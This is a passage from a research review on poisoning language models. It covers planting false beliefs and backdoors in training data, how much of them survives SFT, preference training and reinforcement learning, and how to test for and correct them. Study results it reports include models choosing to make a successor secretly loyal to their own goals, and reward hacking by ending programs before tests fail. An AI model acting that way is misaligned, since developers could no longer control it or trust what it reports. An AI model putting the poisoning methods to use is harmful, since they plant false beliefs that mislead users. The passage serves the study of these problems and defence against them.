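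The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. In the main versions, planted documents made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages, or 5.5 billion in total. That is 55 times the planted text in each of Zhang and colleagues' belief models. Language models wrote about 2,800 documents for each of 2,671 situations, in forms including news articles, research papers and science fiction.

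Post-training followed the SFT and DPO stages of the Olmo 3 recipe, with no reinforcement learning. SFT used 2.15 million conversations, of which only 7,132 came from OpenAssistant, one of the two datasets in the earlier experiment. The paper's main text gives 270,000 preference pairs for DPO, but a table adds up to 259,922, and an appendix gives the figure of 150,000 mentioned earlier.

The test put the model in one of the situations and offered two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one example, the model is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action. The researchers tested the finished assistants with several instructions, including "You are an AI assistant" and a longer one that also calls the assistant helpful, honest and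 harmless.

| Planted documents | Before post-training | After, told it is an AI assistant | After, told it is also helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Good behaviour, throughout | 9.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |
| Bad behaviour, throughout | 50.8% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 67.2% | 46.8% | 42.3% |
| Bad behaviour, final continual pretraining only | 73.5% | 47.5% | 42.6% |

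The expectation that AI systems behave well persisted. With the longer instruction, the model that had read about well-behaved AI systems chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model without planted documents. The rates were 7% and 31% on 1,503 further questions for which the researchers had written no documents. The model had therefore learned something more general than the right answers to particular situations.

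Planting bad expectations throughout training had the opposite effect. Before post-training, that model was somewhat worse than the one trained without planted documents, but afterwards it was clearly better. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. They have no clear explanation for why the same model's rate of misaligned choices fell early in midtraining, while it was still being trained on documents about misaligned AI.

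Some of the gap could also be chance variation between training runs, because the researchers trained each version only once. In addition, the model without planted documents had the strongest tendency to pick an answer because of its position in the list. The test presents each question in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would give the misaligned answer exactly 50% of the time. A strong position bias therefore pushes the misaligned-answer rate towards 50%, and could make the model without planted documents look worse than its preferences alone would.

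Bad expectations did persist when the researchers planted them late. One version received them only in midtraining, and another in a final stage of continual pretraining on one billion tokens, half of which were planted. Both saw about 500 million planted tokens, less than a tenth as many as the version that had them throughout. With the longer instruction, both still chose the misaligned action about 42% of the time after post-training, roughly 9 points more than the model without planted documents. This comparison is also better controlled, because the late versions started from the same pretrained model as the one without planted documents.

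Post-training still removed most of the late effect. The two late versions were 22 and 29 points worse than the model without planted documents before post-training. Afterwards, the gap was 6 or 7 points with the short instruction and about 9 with the longer one. A much larger share of the gap survived for good expectations planted throughout, where it fell from 35 points to 29 or 24, depending on the instruction.

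### Dispositions and facts

These results concern a disposition to act in a certain way, and post-training directly shapes how an assistant acts. The SFT data included 150,000 safety examples, mostly about dangerous or toxic requests rather than deception or power-seeking. They still trained the model to behave as a responsible assistant, which worked against bad expectations about AI and was mostly consistent with good ones. Post-training would have no comparable effect on the printer claim unless some of the responses discussed printers. A false claim about an obscure subject might therefore survive post-training better than a bad disposition.

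The experiment also does not show whether the planted claims themselves survived. The documents described AI systems in general, but the test covered only what the model itself would do. A model could still believe that AI systems often deceive people but have learned in post-training that an assistant like itself should not. The belief would then have survived without its effect on behaviour. One could check by asking the post-trained models factual questions, such as how AI systems usually respond when someone tries to shut them down, but *Alignment Pretraining* reports no such test.

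Even for dispositions, how much survives post-training depends on the measure. The researchers also gave the models a personality questionnaire that included questions about manipulativeness and lack of empathy. Before post-training, the models with good expectations scored lower on two of the traits it measured than the models with bad or no added expectations. Post-training removed most of this difference, but the models still differed widely in how often they chose misaligned actions.

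The researchers trained the finished assistants on another 1.86 million conversations on unrelated subjects, consisting of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Rates of misaligned choices stayed close to where post-training had left them and did not return to the levels before it. This suggests that the differences between the versions would last through ordinary later updates. The result is weaker evidence about updates that target the behaviour directly.

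Reinforcement learning is the main stage missing from both experiments with planted claims or expectations. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived a round of it, but that round rewarded correct shell commands and so would not have trained against a claim about printers. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward factual accuracy, and neither study shows how that would affect a planted belief.

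### Test data in a large public model

Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, could provide a more realistic test. Its developers deliberately put harmless false claims into the pretraining data, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) describe in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*. They trained both models on 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as Zhang and colleagues used, and then applied SFT and a form of preference training.

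The false claims are about Pokémon. For each one, the developers added 50 documents: fan website posts, chats and dense paragraphs that restate the claim in many ways. The training data also contains correct information about the same Pokémon, which contradicts the claims. The developers also planted a backdoor that makes the model answer English questions in German when a trigger appears, using 50 conversations, each included twice.

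The planted text is a tiny part of the data. Even if each backdoor conversation were 1,000 tokens long, the 100 copies would make up less than a hundred-millionth of the training tokens. The developers added the planted text only in the early stages of pretraining. The larger model then trained on about 6 trillion more tokens without it, and the smaller one on about 8 trillion, before post-training began.

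Hernández-Cano and colleagues report no results for either test, and as of early December 2026 no one else appears to have published any. Anyone could run the tests, because the developers have released the models, including versions saved during training, and offer the planted documents for download on their Hugging Face page, swiss-ai.

A useful test would question the model soon after it read the planted documents, at the end of pretraining, after SFT and after preference training. Testing only the finished assistant would repeat the problem with the jailbreak. If the assistant gave the correct facts about Pokémon, the false claims might have faded during the trillions of later tokens, or 50 documents might have been too few to plant them at all, just as 100 were too few for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. If the model still gave the false claims at the end of pretraining, the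 later measurements would show how much of a false belief SFT and preference training remove.

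## Why post-training can leave a false fact untouched

Post-training adjusts a model on a limited set of prompts, and most false claims are about subjects that those prompts never cover. The objectives of SFT and preference training show what should happen to the printer belief in that case.

### Questions outside the fine-tuning data

SFT makes the example responses more probable by minimising this loss:

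$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{SFT}}}\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here *θ* stands for the model's weights, *x* for a prompt and *y* for the response to imitate. The average runs over the SFT dataset. The loss has a term for the printer question only if the dataset contains that question. Two models that assign the same probability to every SFT response have the same loss, even if one favours Brand A and the other Brand B.

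The printer answer can still change, because the model uses the same weights for all its answers. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analysed this side effect. A model gives every possible next token a raw score *z* before converting the scores into probabilities. One training step on prompt *x* and response *y* changes the scores after a different prompt *x′* by approximately

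$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\, K(x',x)\, G(x,y)$$

*G* is the model's error on the training example, *K* measures how strongly the two prompts depend on the same weights, and *η* is the step size. The full formula has another factor that converts scores into log-probabilities, but it cancels when we compare two answers. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to the first token of a response, which is enough for a one-word answer.

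The side effect is small if the model already predicts the training response well, or if the two prompts have little in common inside the network. The formula does not depend on whether the printer claim is true, so a training step may strengthen or weaken the belief. For example, Ren and Sutherland suggest that a fine-tuned model may answer one question with facts from the response to another. An SFT response praising Brand A's cameras could then strengthen the printer belief.

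### The arithmetic of preference training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* that predicts raters' choices. They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as

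$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$$

where *π* is the model in training, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved. A larger *β* makes movement more expensive. For any one prompt, the best possible solution, written in logarithms, is

$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

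*Z* only makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it disappears when we subtract the equation for "Brand B" from the one for "Brand A":

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} + \frac{r(A)-r(B)}{\beta}$$

The new log-odds of the false answer over the true one equal the old log-odds plus the reward difference divided by *β*. Suppose the false answer starts 1 nat ahead, meaning its log-probability is higher by 1 and it is about 2.7 times as likely as the true answer. If no comparison involves the claim and the two answers earn the same reward, the false answer stays 1 nat ahead. If *β* is 0.1 and the true answer earns 0.1 more, the added term is −1 and the two answers become equally likely.

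*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the solution to KL-penalised RL as a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. In this idealised account, a false fact persists because nobody rates it, so there is no evidence to change the prior.

A very slight preference for the true answer among raters would remove a small lead. In the standard model of rater choice, a reward difference of 0.1 means that raters choose the true answer 52.5% of the time. To remove a lead of 5 nats, they would have to choose it 62% of the time, and to remove a lead of 10 nats, 73%.

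DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. Write *m*(*y*) for the change in the log-probability of a response *y* since DPO began. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\, m(y_w) - \beta\, m(y_l)\right)\right]$$

where *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred response, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the other one, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The average covers only the pairs that someone compared. As with SFT, an answer outside those pairs can change only through shared weights.

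DPO also doesn't account for how strong a false belief is at the start. Its loss depends only on changes from the model's starting point, which are zero when training begins. So a pair that corrects the printer claim gets the same initial weight whether the false answer leads by 1 nat or by 10.

Preference training can also hide a belief without changing it. In the example from the first section, the poisoned model gave "Brand A" a probability of 6%, "Brand B" 3% and "It depends on the model" 40%. Suppose raters like cautious answers, so that this last reply earns a reward 0.2 higher than every other reply. With *β* at 0.1, its probability rises to 83%, while "Brand A" falls to 1.7% and "Brand B" to 0.8%. Users rarely see the false claim, but the model is still about twice as likely to answer "Brand A" as "Brand B".

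### Where real training departs from the formula

Developers stop training long before a model reaches the best possible solution, and they have few ratings on any one subject. Distinguishing a 52.5% preference from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 1,500 independent ratings. If the preference data contains only one pair about printers, the direction of training depends on which answer that one rater happened to choose. If every rater makes the same choice, the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the answers grows, so the size of the change depends on when training stops.

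Ren and Sutherland found that running DPO for too long makes even the preferred responses less likely. In their analysis, lowering the probability of an already unlikely response shifts probability towards the model's most likely answer. If that answer is the false claim, this could increase its lead over the alternatives.

Equal reward is also an assumption. A reward model scores every answer, including answers to questions that no rater saw, and it may give "Brand A" a slightly higher score for reasons unrelated to reliability. Exactly equal rewards leave the log-odds unchanged after any number of training rounds, but repeated training can amplify the effect of a small difference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that *k* rounds of training, each starting from the previous round's model and using it as the new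 reference, have the same theoretical solution as one round with *β* divided by *k*. After four rounds at a *β* of 0.1, a reward difference of only 0.025 shifts the log-odds by 1 nat.

The raters may share the false belief, especially if they have read the same fake reviews. If 52.5% of them prefer "Brand A", the lead in the example grows from 1 nat to 2. Rafailov and colleagues say that a model should know about a misconception that half of people believe without asserting it in half of its answers. But if the raters are also evenly split, and judge only by what they believe, the two answers get equal rewards and training leaves the starting model's preference unchanged.

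### Stored facts before and after post-training

If post-training mostly leaves stored facts unchanged, the parts of a network that handle them should look similar before and after it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama and Mistral models in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They asked each model whether statements were true, using pairs such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". They then copied the model's internal state for the true statement into its processing of the false one, at one layer and one word at a time. If copying at a given location moved the answer towards "TRUE", they inferred that the location helped to store or retrieve the fact.

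For Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting maps were almost the same before and after post-training, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 on seven sets of statements. One of the sets came from facts in the SFT data of a related model, so the result does not depend on testing only unfamiliar subjects. Copying internal states from the pretrained model into the finished assistant almost always worked, but copying them in the other direction often failed. Post-training apparently added new ways of representing facts but left the old ones usable.

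The models' internal distinction between true and false statements also carried over. A classifier built on the pretrained Llama model's internal states worked on the finished assistant nearly as well as one built on the assistant's own states, with differences of less than 4 percentage points. Refusal of harmful requests, which post-training targets directly, did not carry over in the same way. The assistant refused 98% of harmful prompts, but only 1% after Du and colleagues removed the internal pattern they had linked to refusal. It still refused 95% when they instead removed the corresponding pattern found in the pretrained model.

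These results fit the idealised account, though they don't test it directly. Du and colleagues studied ordinary facts, not planted ones. They also set the weaker half of the range of effects to zero before comparing models, which makes their maps coarse. And matching locations don't guarantee matching content, since a model that had come to place Milan in Greece might still retrieve the answer from the same layers. An earlier paper, *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning* (Zhang and Wu, 2024), provides separate support for the account. It found that models learn factual knowledge slowly during fine-tuning.

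### Side effects on other facts

SFT does damage a model's knowledge of some facts that are not in the training examples. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman et al., April 2026) reports an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. On facts that the model already knew and that were not in the training examples, its accuracy was 82.0% before SFT and 79.5% after ordinary SFT, a loss of only 2.6 points. The loss is 7.4 points when measured from 86.9%, the highest accuracy in any run. That peak was above the starting score probably because early training had taught the model how to answer such questions.

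In a more controlled experiment, Kaplan and colleagues trained the model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Accuracy on other known facts first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When they left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%, which shows that learning those facts caused the damage. This agrees with the side-effect formula, in which training on something the model already predicts well produces little change.

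The damage was greatest for facts that resembled the new ones. The researchers invented place names such as "Bergadena" by combining pieces of real ones, and taught the model which country each was in. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, the model could make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. One million invented names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points from its peak, whereas one million random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", reduced it by at most 4 points. The researchers also tried partly random names in tests with 10,000 facts. The model forgot more when its internal representations of the names were closer to those of real cities.

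Kaplan and colleagues explain forgetting by treating the model as a memory in which similar subjects overlap. Learning a new fact disturbs each stored fact in proportion to how much their subjects overlap. The model loses a stored fact when the accumulated disturbance exceeds that fact's margin, which is its lead over the closest competing answer. The known facts in their experiments were ones the model answered correctly every time, so they probably had wide margins. A planted claim that leads by only 1 nat would be easier to overturn.

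But such interference is a poor way to correct a false belief. In this theory, the disturbances largely average out because they push in different directions. SFT on many new facts about printers might erase the false claim in one model and reinforce it in another. And when a question has many possible answers, a model can lose a false answer without recovering the true one.

Methods that protect true facts from this damage would probably protect planted ones too. One method penalises the model for departing from the predictions it made early in fine-tuning. In the controlled experiment, this cut the loss from about 15 points to 2. Another method trains only the attention layers, which move information between words. It also preserved most of the known facts, but the model learned only about 1% of the new ones. If a developer used this second method, even an SFT response that correctly compared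 the two printer brands might have little effect on the planted belief.

### A pull back towards pretraining

In the cases described so far, the planted belief survived because nothing in post-training opposed it. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that further fine-tuning tends to return a post-trained model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity.

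Their argument starts from the fact that a model that predicts text well can also compress it. They treat training as compressing several datasets at once with limited capacity. If a small new dataset is added to a large pretraining dataset and a much smaller post-training one, the best compromise sacrifices compression of the post-training data first. In their theorem, this compression worsens faster than that of the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly the ratio of the two datasets' sizes.

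In one experiment, researchers saved versions of a model at successive points during SFT, then trained later versions on text written by earlier ones, and earlier versions on text written by later ones. Training a later version on an earlier version's text gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

In another, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe replies, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more of the positive or safe training scored better at first, but lost their gains faster. The initial decline was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

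If the theory applies to facts, a correction made in post-training could be fragile. A model that learned from a few SFT responses that Brand B is more reliable might return to "Brand A" after later fine-tuning. But Ji and colleagues tested sentiment and safety rather than facts, and in the film and safety experiment they deliberately trained towards the opposite behaviour. The theorem also assumes that the model fits all the datasets together, whereas SFT normally uses only the newest one and has no loss term that pulls the model back towards its pretraining data.

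Later work accepts this observation but disputes whether a pull towards pretraining fully explains it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that models fine-tuned to behave badly also returned quickly to normal when trained on harmless data. Elasticity could explain that result, since the models behaved normally before the bad training. But the variety of the earlier examples also mattered. Models that had learned safe behaviour from replies in a fixed template lost it faster than models trained on varied replies, even when the later data was unrelated to safety. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which accepts the elasticity theory, links the reversion mainly to new examples whose responses differ most from what the model would have predicted.

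Huang and colleagues also found that a model can keep traces of earlier training after its behaviour has reverted. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe replies for 1,024 steps, then on unsafe ones until its safety score returned to its starting value. In one run, the average log-probability per token of the safe replies was then −1.041, compared with −1.376 in the original model, so each token was on average about 40% more probable. Models with such traces relearned the earlier behaviour faster. A false belief might likewise leave a trace after it disappears from a model's answers. But the theory covers only SFT on limited data, and Huang and colleagues say that its main assumption does not hold for pretraining, where the printer belief began.

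### Rewards for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can reverse severe damage when the reward checks the damaged skill. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (November 2026), Misra, Vinod and Dai reported experiments on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and school mathematics problems. In some versions of the SFT data, they inserted an error into the worked solutions, such as multiplying instead of dividing, and carried it through to the final answer. In others, they kept the error but restored the correct final answer, or kept the correct solution and changed only the final answer. They also varied the type and position of the errors and the share of corrupted examples, for 361 versions in all, including a clean one.

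Accuracy after SFT was 43.6% with clean examples and 13.8% with only corrupted ones, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers then raised accuracy to about 60% at every level of corruption, close to the result when it followed clean SFT. Accuracy after SFT barely predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning.

The log-odds formula helps explain why the repair was so thorough. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the same solution for reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, though it notes that practical algorithms only approximate it. Misra and colleagues set *β* to 0.01, so if a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one, the theoretical shift in log-odds is 100 nats, enough to overturn almost any preference. The shift is still zero for two answers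 about printers that earn the same reward.

The damage in this experiment was also easier to repair than a belief planted in pretraining. SFT introduced the errors into a pretrained model that could already solve some of the problems, so the model sometimes produced correct solutions that the reward could reinforce. A mathematics problem also contains the information needed to answer it, whereas a model can't learn which printers break down by trying more solutions to algebra problems.

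Checkable rewards could affect the printer claim if answering a problem correctly depended on it. A developer could ask which brand has the lower breakdown rate and reward the true answer, but that would be training on the claim directly. If a word problem instead states both breakdown rates and asks for the expected repair bill, the model could earn the reward by using the rates in the prompt, without changing what it answers from memory.

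## Testing for a planted belief and correcting it

A developer who suspects the printer claim could ask the assistant which brand is more reliable, but the answer "Brand B" would not show that the belief is gone. A model can answer one question correctly, then repeat the false claim when the wording changes or rely on it in a task that never mentions it. Some models instead give the false answer to almost every direct question but rarely act on it.

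### Different questions, different verdicts

Tian and Rizoiu trained Llama-3.1-8B on 128 false statements about each of 12 countries' capitals, then tested for the false beliefs in several ways. The model assigned the false capital a higher probability than the true one for all 12 countries. When they asked it to name each capital, one reply was just the false city's name and another five gave the false city in a full sentence, so the score is 1 or 6 out of 12 depending on whether full sentences count. When they asked for a factual sentence instead of a name, 11 of the 12 replies were false.

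A Qwen model trained on the same false capitals showed the opposite pattern, naming the false city for 11 of the 12 countries but writing a true sentence for all 12. Each result comes from a single training run, so the contrast between the two models may not be reliable. Still, a tester who asked only one question could have concluded that the belief was almost absent or almost universal, depending on the question.

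### Belief depth

All of these questions are about the fact itself. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader measure, belief depth, which covers whether a model uses an implanted claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally in the same way as genuine knowledge.

The researchers implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. Each document was about 500 tokens long, for a total of about 20 million tokens per fact. The researchers mixed these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama to predict the next token, as in pretraining.

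The researchers added the facts to Llama after it had already been instruction-tuned, and did no further post-training. The experiment therefore shows how deeply a belief can be implanted, but not whether a belief survives post-training.

The facts ranged across four levels of plausibility. The last column of the table shows the results of the strictest internal test, which used 20 facts in a smaller model and is explained below.

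| Type of false fact | Example | Facts the internal test missed |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | All |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | None |
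| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | None |

For related tasks, the researchers chose requests that depend on the fact without stating it. One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To test whether the model believed this, they asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The models generally used the implanted facts in such tasks, though less consistently when the facts were blatantly false.

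With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, using more kinds of document hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the claim in related tasks. An attacker who posts the same sentence everywhere might therefore plant a claim that the model repeats but seldom applies.

To challenge the claims, the researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Most of the plausible claims withstood all three challenges, and the models sometimes defended them with details from the training documents. Belief in blatant falsehoods was less robust. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that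 stated it.

More reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering, and it switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases.

Challenging a model reveals differences between beliefs that other tests miss. Llama also used false facts in related tasks when a persuasive prompt told it they were true, but it often abandoned them when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a similar weakness in models trained to accept whatever facts their prompt lists. Under repeated push-back, those models abandoned false facts more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

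The judge, another language model, decided whether each answer fitted the true or the false version. The researchers left out ambiguous answers, which makes the beliefs look stronger than a user would find them. If a model replied "It depends" to 90 of 100 questions and gave the false claim in 8 of the other 10, its score would be 80%.

For the internal tests, Slocum and colleagues used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. They trained one to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. The probe mostly classified the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods.

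The stricter test gave the probe a better chance of finding a difference. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and included in the test 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the one left out. As the table shows, these probes detected the less plausible falsehoods but missed many of the plausible ones.

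The probe may have responded to traces of the synthetic documents' style rather than to disbelief in the claim, since those documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than web text does. Like the late-layer shift found by Churina and colleagues, the difference it detected shows where or how the model changed, but not whether the model still holds the true answer.

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, false claims usually took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The lower figure matches the dose per claim estimated above for the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document stating that its content was false, but this weakened belief only in the blatant falsehoods. A web page that repeats a plausible rumour at length might therefore still teach it to a model, even if the page labels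 the rumour false.

### A belief that passed the tests but failed in training

Even a claim that passes such tests may have little influence on what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward without doing the task, for example by ending a program before any test can fail. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other settings. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case largely prevents the wider misbehaviour.

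Jose and Stastny tried to use a belief to provide the same protection. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. In tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model expressed this view when asked, applied it in related tasks and maintained it when challenged.

After reinforcement learning taught it to reward hack, the model with the planted belief misbehaved more than models that had never seen the documents, so the belief did not protect it. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. The documents had already caused some misbehaviour before reinforcement learning, which accounts for part of the gap. In a separate experiment, documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views carried those views into the trained model. Jose and Stastny suggest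 that documents can create a new association more reliably than override an old one.

The planted belief in that study was a value judgement, so the result may not apply to facts. But the printer claim would also have to override an existing belief if the model had already learned from honest reviews that Brand B was more reliable.

### From answers to decisions

People often use a model's answers to make a decision. Tian and Rizoiu measure this step with the guessing game described earlier, which they call Guess the Capital. The board shows eight cities: a country's true capital, the false one from the training text and six others. A player follows a fixed rule to pick one city, using only the model's answers to the seven yes-or-no questions.

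Every city appears in a different set of questions, so each has its own pattern of seven correct answers. The player picks the city whose pattern is closest to the answers the model gave. Any two patterns differ in four places, so a single wrong answer cannot change the choice. The false capital can beat the true one only if the model's answers match its pattern on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if the tie-break also favours it.

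A model that consistently believed Berlin was the capital of France would lead the player to Berlin every time. The eight models in the main comparison led the player there far less often, although they almost always preferred the false capital in direct comparisons.

The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, preferred the false capital to the true one in 100% of comparisons and chose it from all eight cities 94.5% of the time. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it favoured the false one only 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for models trained on true statements. In the full game, the rate was 21.3%. Most of the drop therefore came from asking about a group of cities, and less from the game's tolerance for errors.

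The training text may explain why these beliefs were so shallow. In the experiments with the smaller Qwen models, Tian and Rizoiu repeated five sentence templates, and each country's true capital also appeared in 465 statements. Slocum and colleagues used far more varied documents that consistently supported the false claim. Fake printer reviews would probably fall in between, since they vary in wording but compete with honest ones.

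A model's decisions can also change when its direct answer is still correct. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in just under half of cases, and those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which false training changed a correct choice to the false capital. The true answer's average lead in those cases was 0.15 nats per token, compared with 18.4 in the matched control. A test that records only which answer the model prefers would miss this change.

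The player also picked other wrong cities more often. With Gemma-2-9B, it picked the true capital in 61.7% of games, compared with 88.1% for the matched control. The false capital accounted for 10.3 points of that 26.4-point drop, and other cities accounted for the rest. When some of a model's answers fit the true capital and others fit the false one, the answers taken together can fit a third city best.

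A false belief may also affect an answer only if the model states it first. Tian and Rizoiu asked three 1.5-billion-parameter models for the currency or continent of various countries' capitals. The models gave the false city's currency or continent on 1 of 231 questions when asked for the answer alone, and on 63 when asked to name the capital first. One model correctly gave the Chilean peso when asked only for the currency, but answered "Berlin" and then "Euro" when asked to name Chile's capital first. The comparison does not prove that the belief was inactive in the short answers, because a model can recall a country's currency without considering its capital.

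### Decisions after the number has faded

The bushfire experiment tested decisions based on a real false story. As described earlier, the models largely stopped giving the false figure of 183 charges but kept claiming that police had arrested people for arson. (The main text of the paper names the model as Qwen3.5, but the appendix describes a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.)

Tian and Rizoiu also used the reported number to make a simple decision based on whether it exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true number, 24, exceeds neither. As replies of 183 became rare, wrong decisions rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96, as many of the models had switched to 133, which leads to the same wrong decisions.

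The false posts caused only some of these errors, because the models already did the task badly. Models trained on neutral text made 68 wrong decisions out of 96 at the end, up from 55, and those trained on corrected posts made 48. A tester who searched only for "183" would have missed most of the remaining damage.

Evidence in the prompt helped. When the researchers explained how criminal charges differ from broader legal action, none of the 12 answers from models trained on the false posts claimed arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. Retrieved documents might also keep a planted belief out of an answer, as long as the system doesn't discard them for contradicting what the model learned in training.

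### Two ways to correct a false fact

A developer who finds a planted belief could remove the false pages and continue training, or add text that states the truth. Tian and Rizoiu tried both, with the same amount of training for each.

Further training without the false statements did not remove the belief. The Qwen model described earlier, which had read true and false statements side by side, gave the false capitals more often in all three runs after further training on text that left out those countries. In smaller tests, after training on new background text, Llama still asserted the false capital for 11 of 12 countries and Gemma for all 12. The backdoors described earlier did fade under clean training, but slowly.

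Training on true statements quickly restored the direct answers. The Qwen models preferred the true capital in all 165 comparisons after 512 updates and in 163 after 2,048.

The effect on decisions depended on how the researchers planted the false capitals. In another experiment, the false statements replaced the true ones altogether. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons in every run. But the player picked the true capital in only 10.8% of games, less than the 12.5% expected by chance. Clean models given the same correction picked it in 88.4% of games.

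The corrected models had lost the ability to answer the game's questions. They answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was right. They did badly even on questions that grouped the true and false capitals together, where both beliefs lead to the same answer, with 39.1% accuracy compared with 86.1% for corrected clean models. The player also picked the false capital in only 25 of 825 games, so the game results do not mean that the false belief survived undetected.

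The correction appears to have caused the loss. The poisoned models scored 81.1–93.5% in the game before the correction. Further training without the false statements did much less damage, and the same correction did little harm to clean models. Something about learning the false capitals first made the correction destructive, but Tian and Rizoiu do not identify the mechanism.

The result was milder when the false statements had been mixed with true ones. After correction, clean and poisoned models both showed a 98.8% preference for the true capital. The poisoned models' game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and they scored higher than clean models in some runs and lower in others. This version is closer to the printer example, because a developer's web data would normally contain some honest reviews.

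Even there, correction left differences that did not show in the direct answers. The true capital's median lead in log-probability was 4.5–5.1 in the corrected poisoned models and 12.9–16.8 in the corrected clean ones. The false capital was also easier to bring back in the poisoned models, which used it in 125 of 165 games when the researchers instructed them to, compared with 72 for the clean models.

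These correction results rest on little evidence, since both come from one 1.5-billion-parameter model with three runs each. The researchers had planned to repeat the replacement experiment with three models and three kinds of fact, but in six of the nine combinations the clean models could not play the game well enough for the experiment to begin. In two of the remaining three, some clean models failed later. False text was also far more common than it would be on the web. In the related experiments with 1,000 false statements per country, it made up about 35% of the training tokens.

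True statements are the better remedy when the developer knows which false fact to correct, but the developer should test the model's other abilities afterwards.

### Searching for an unknown belief

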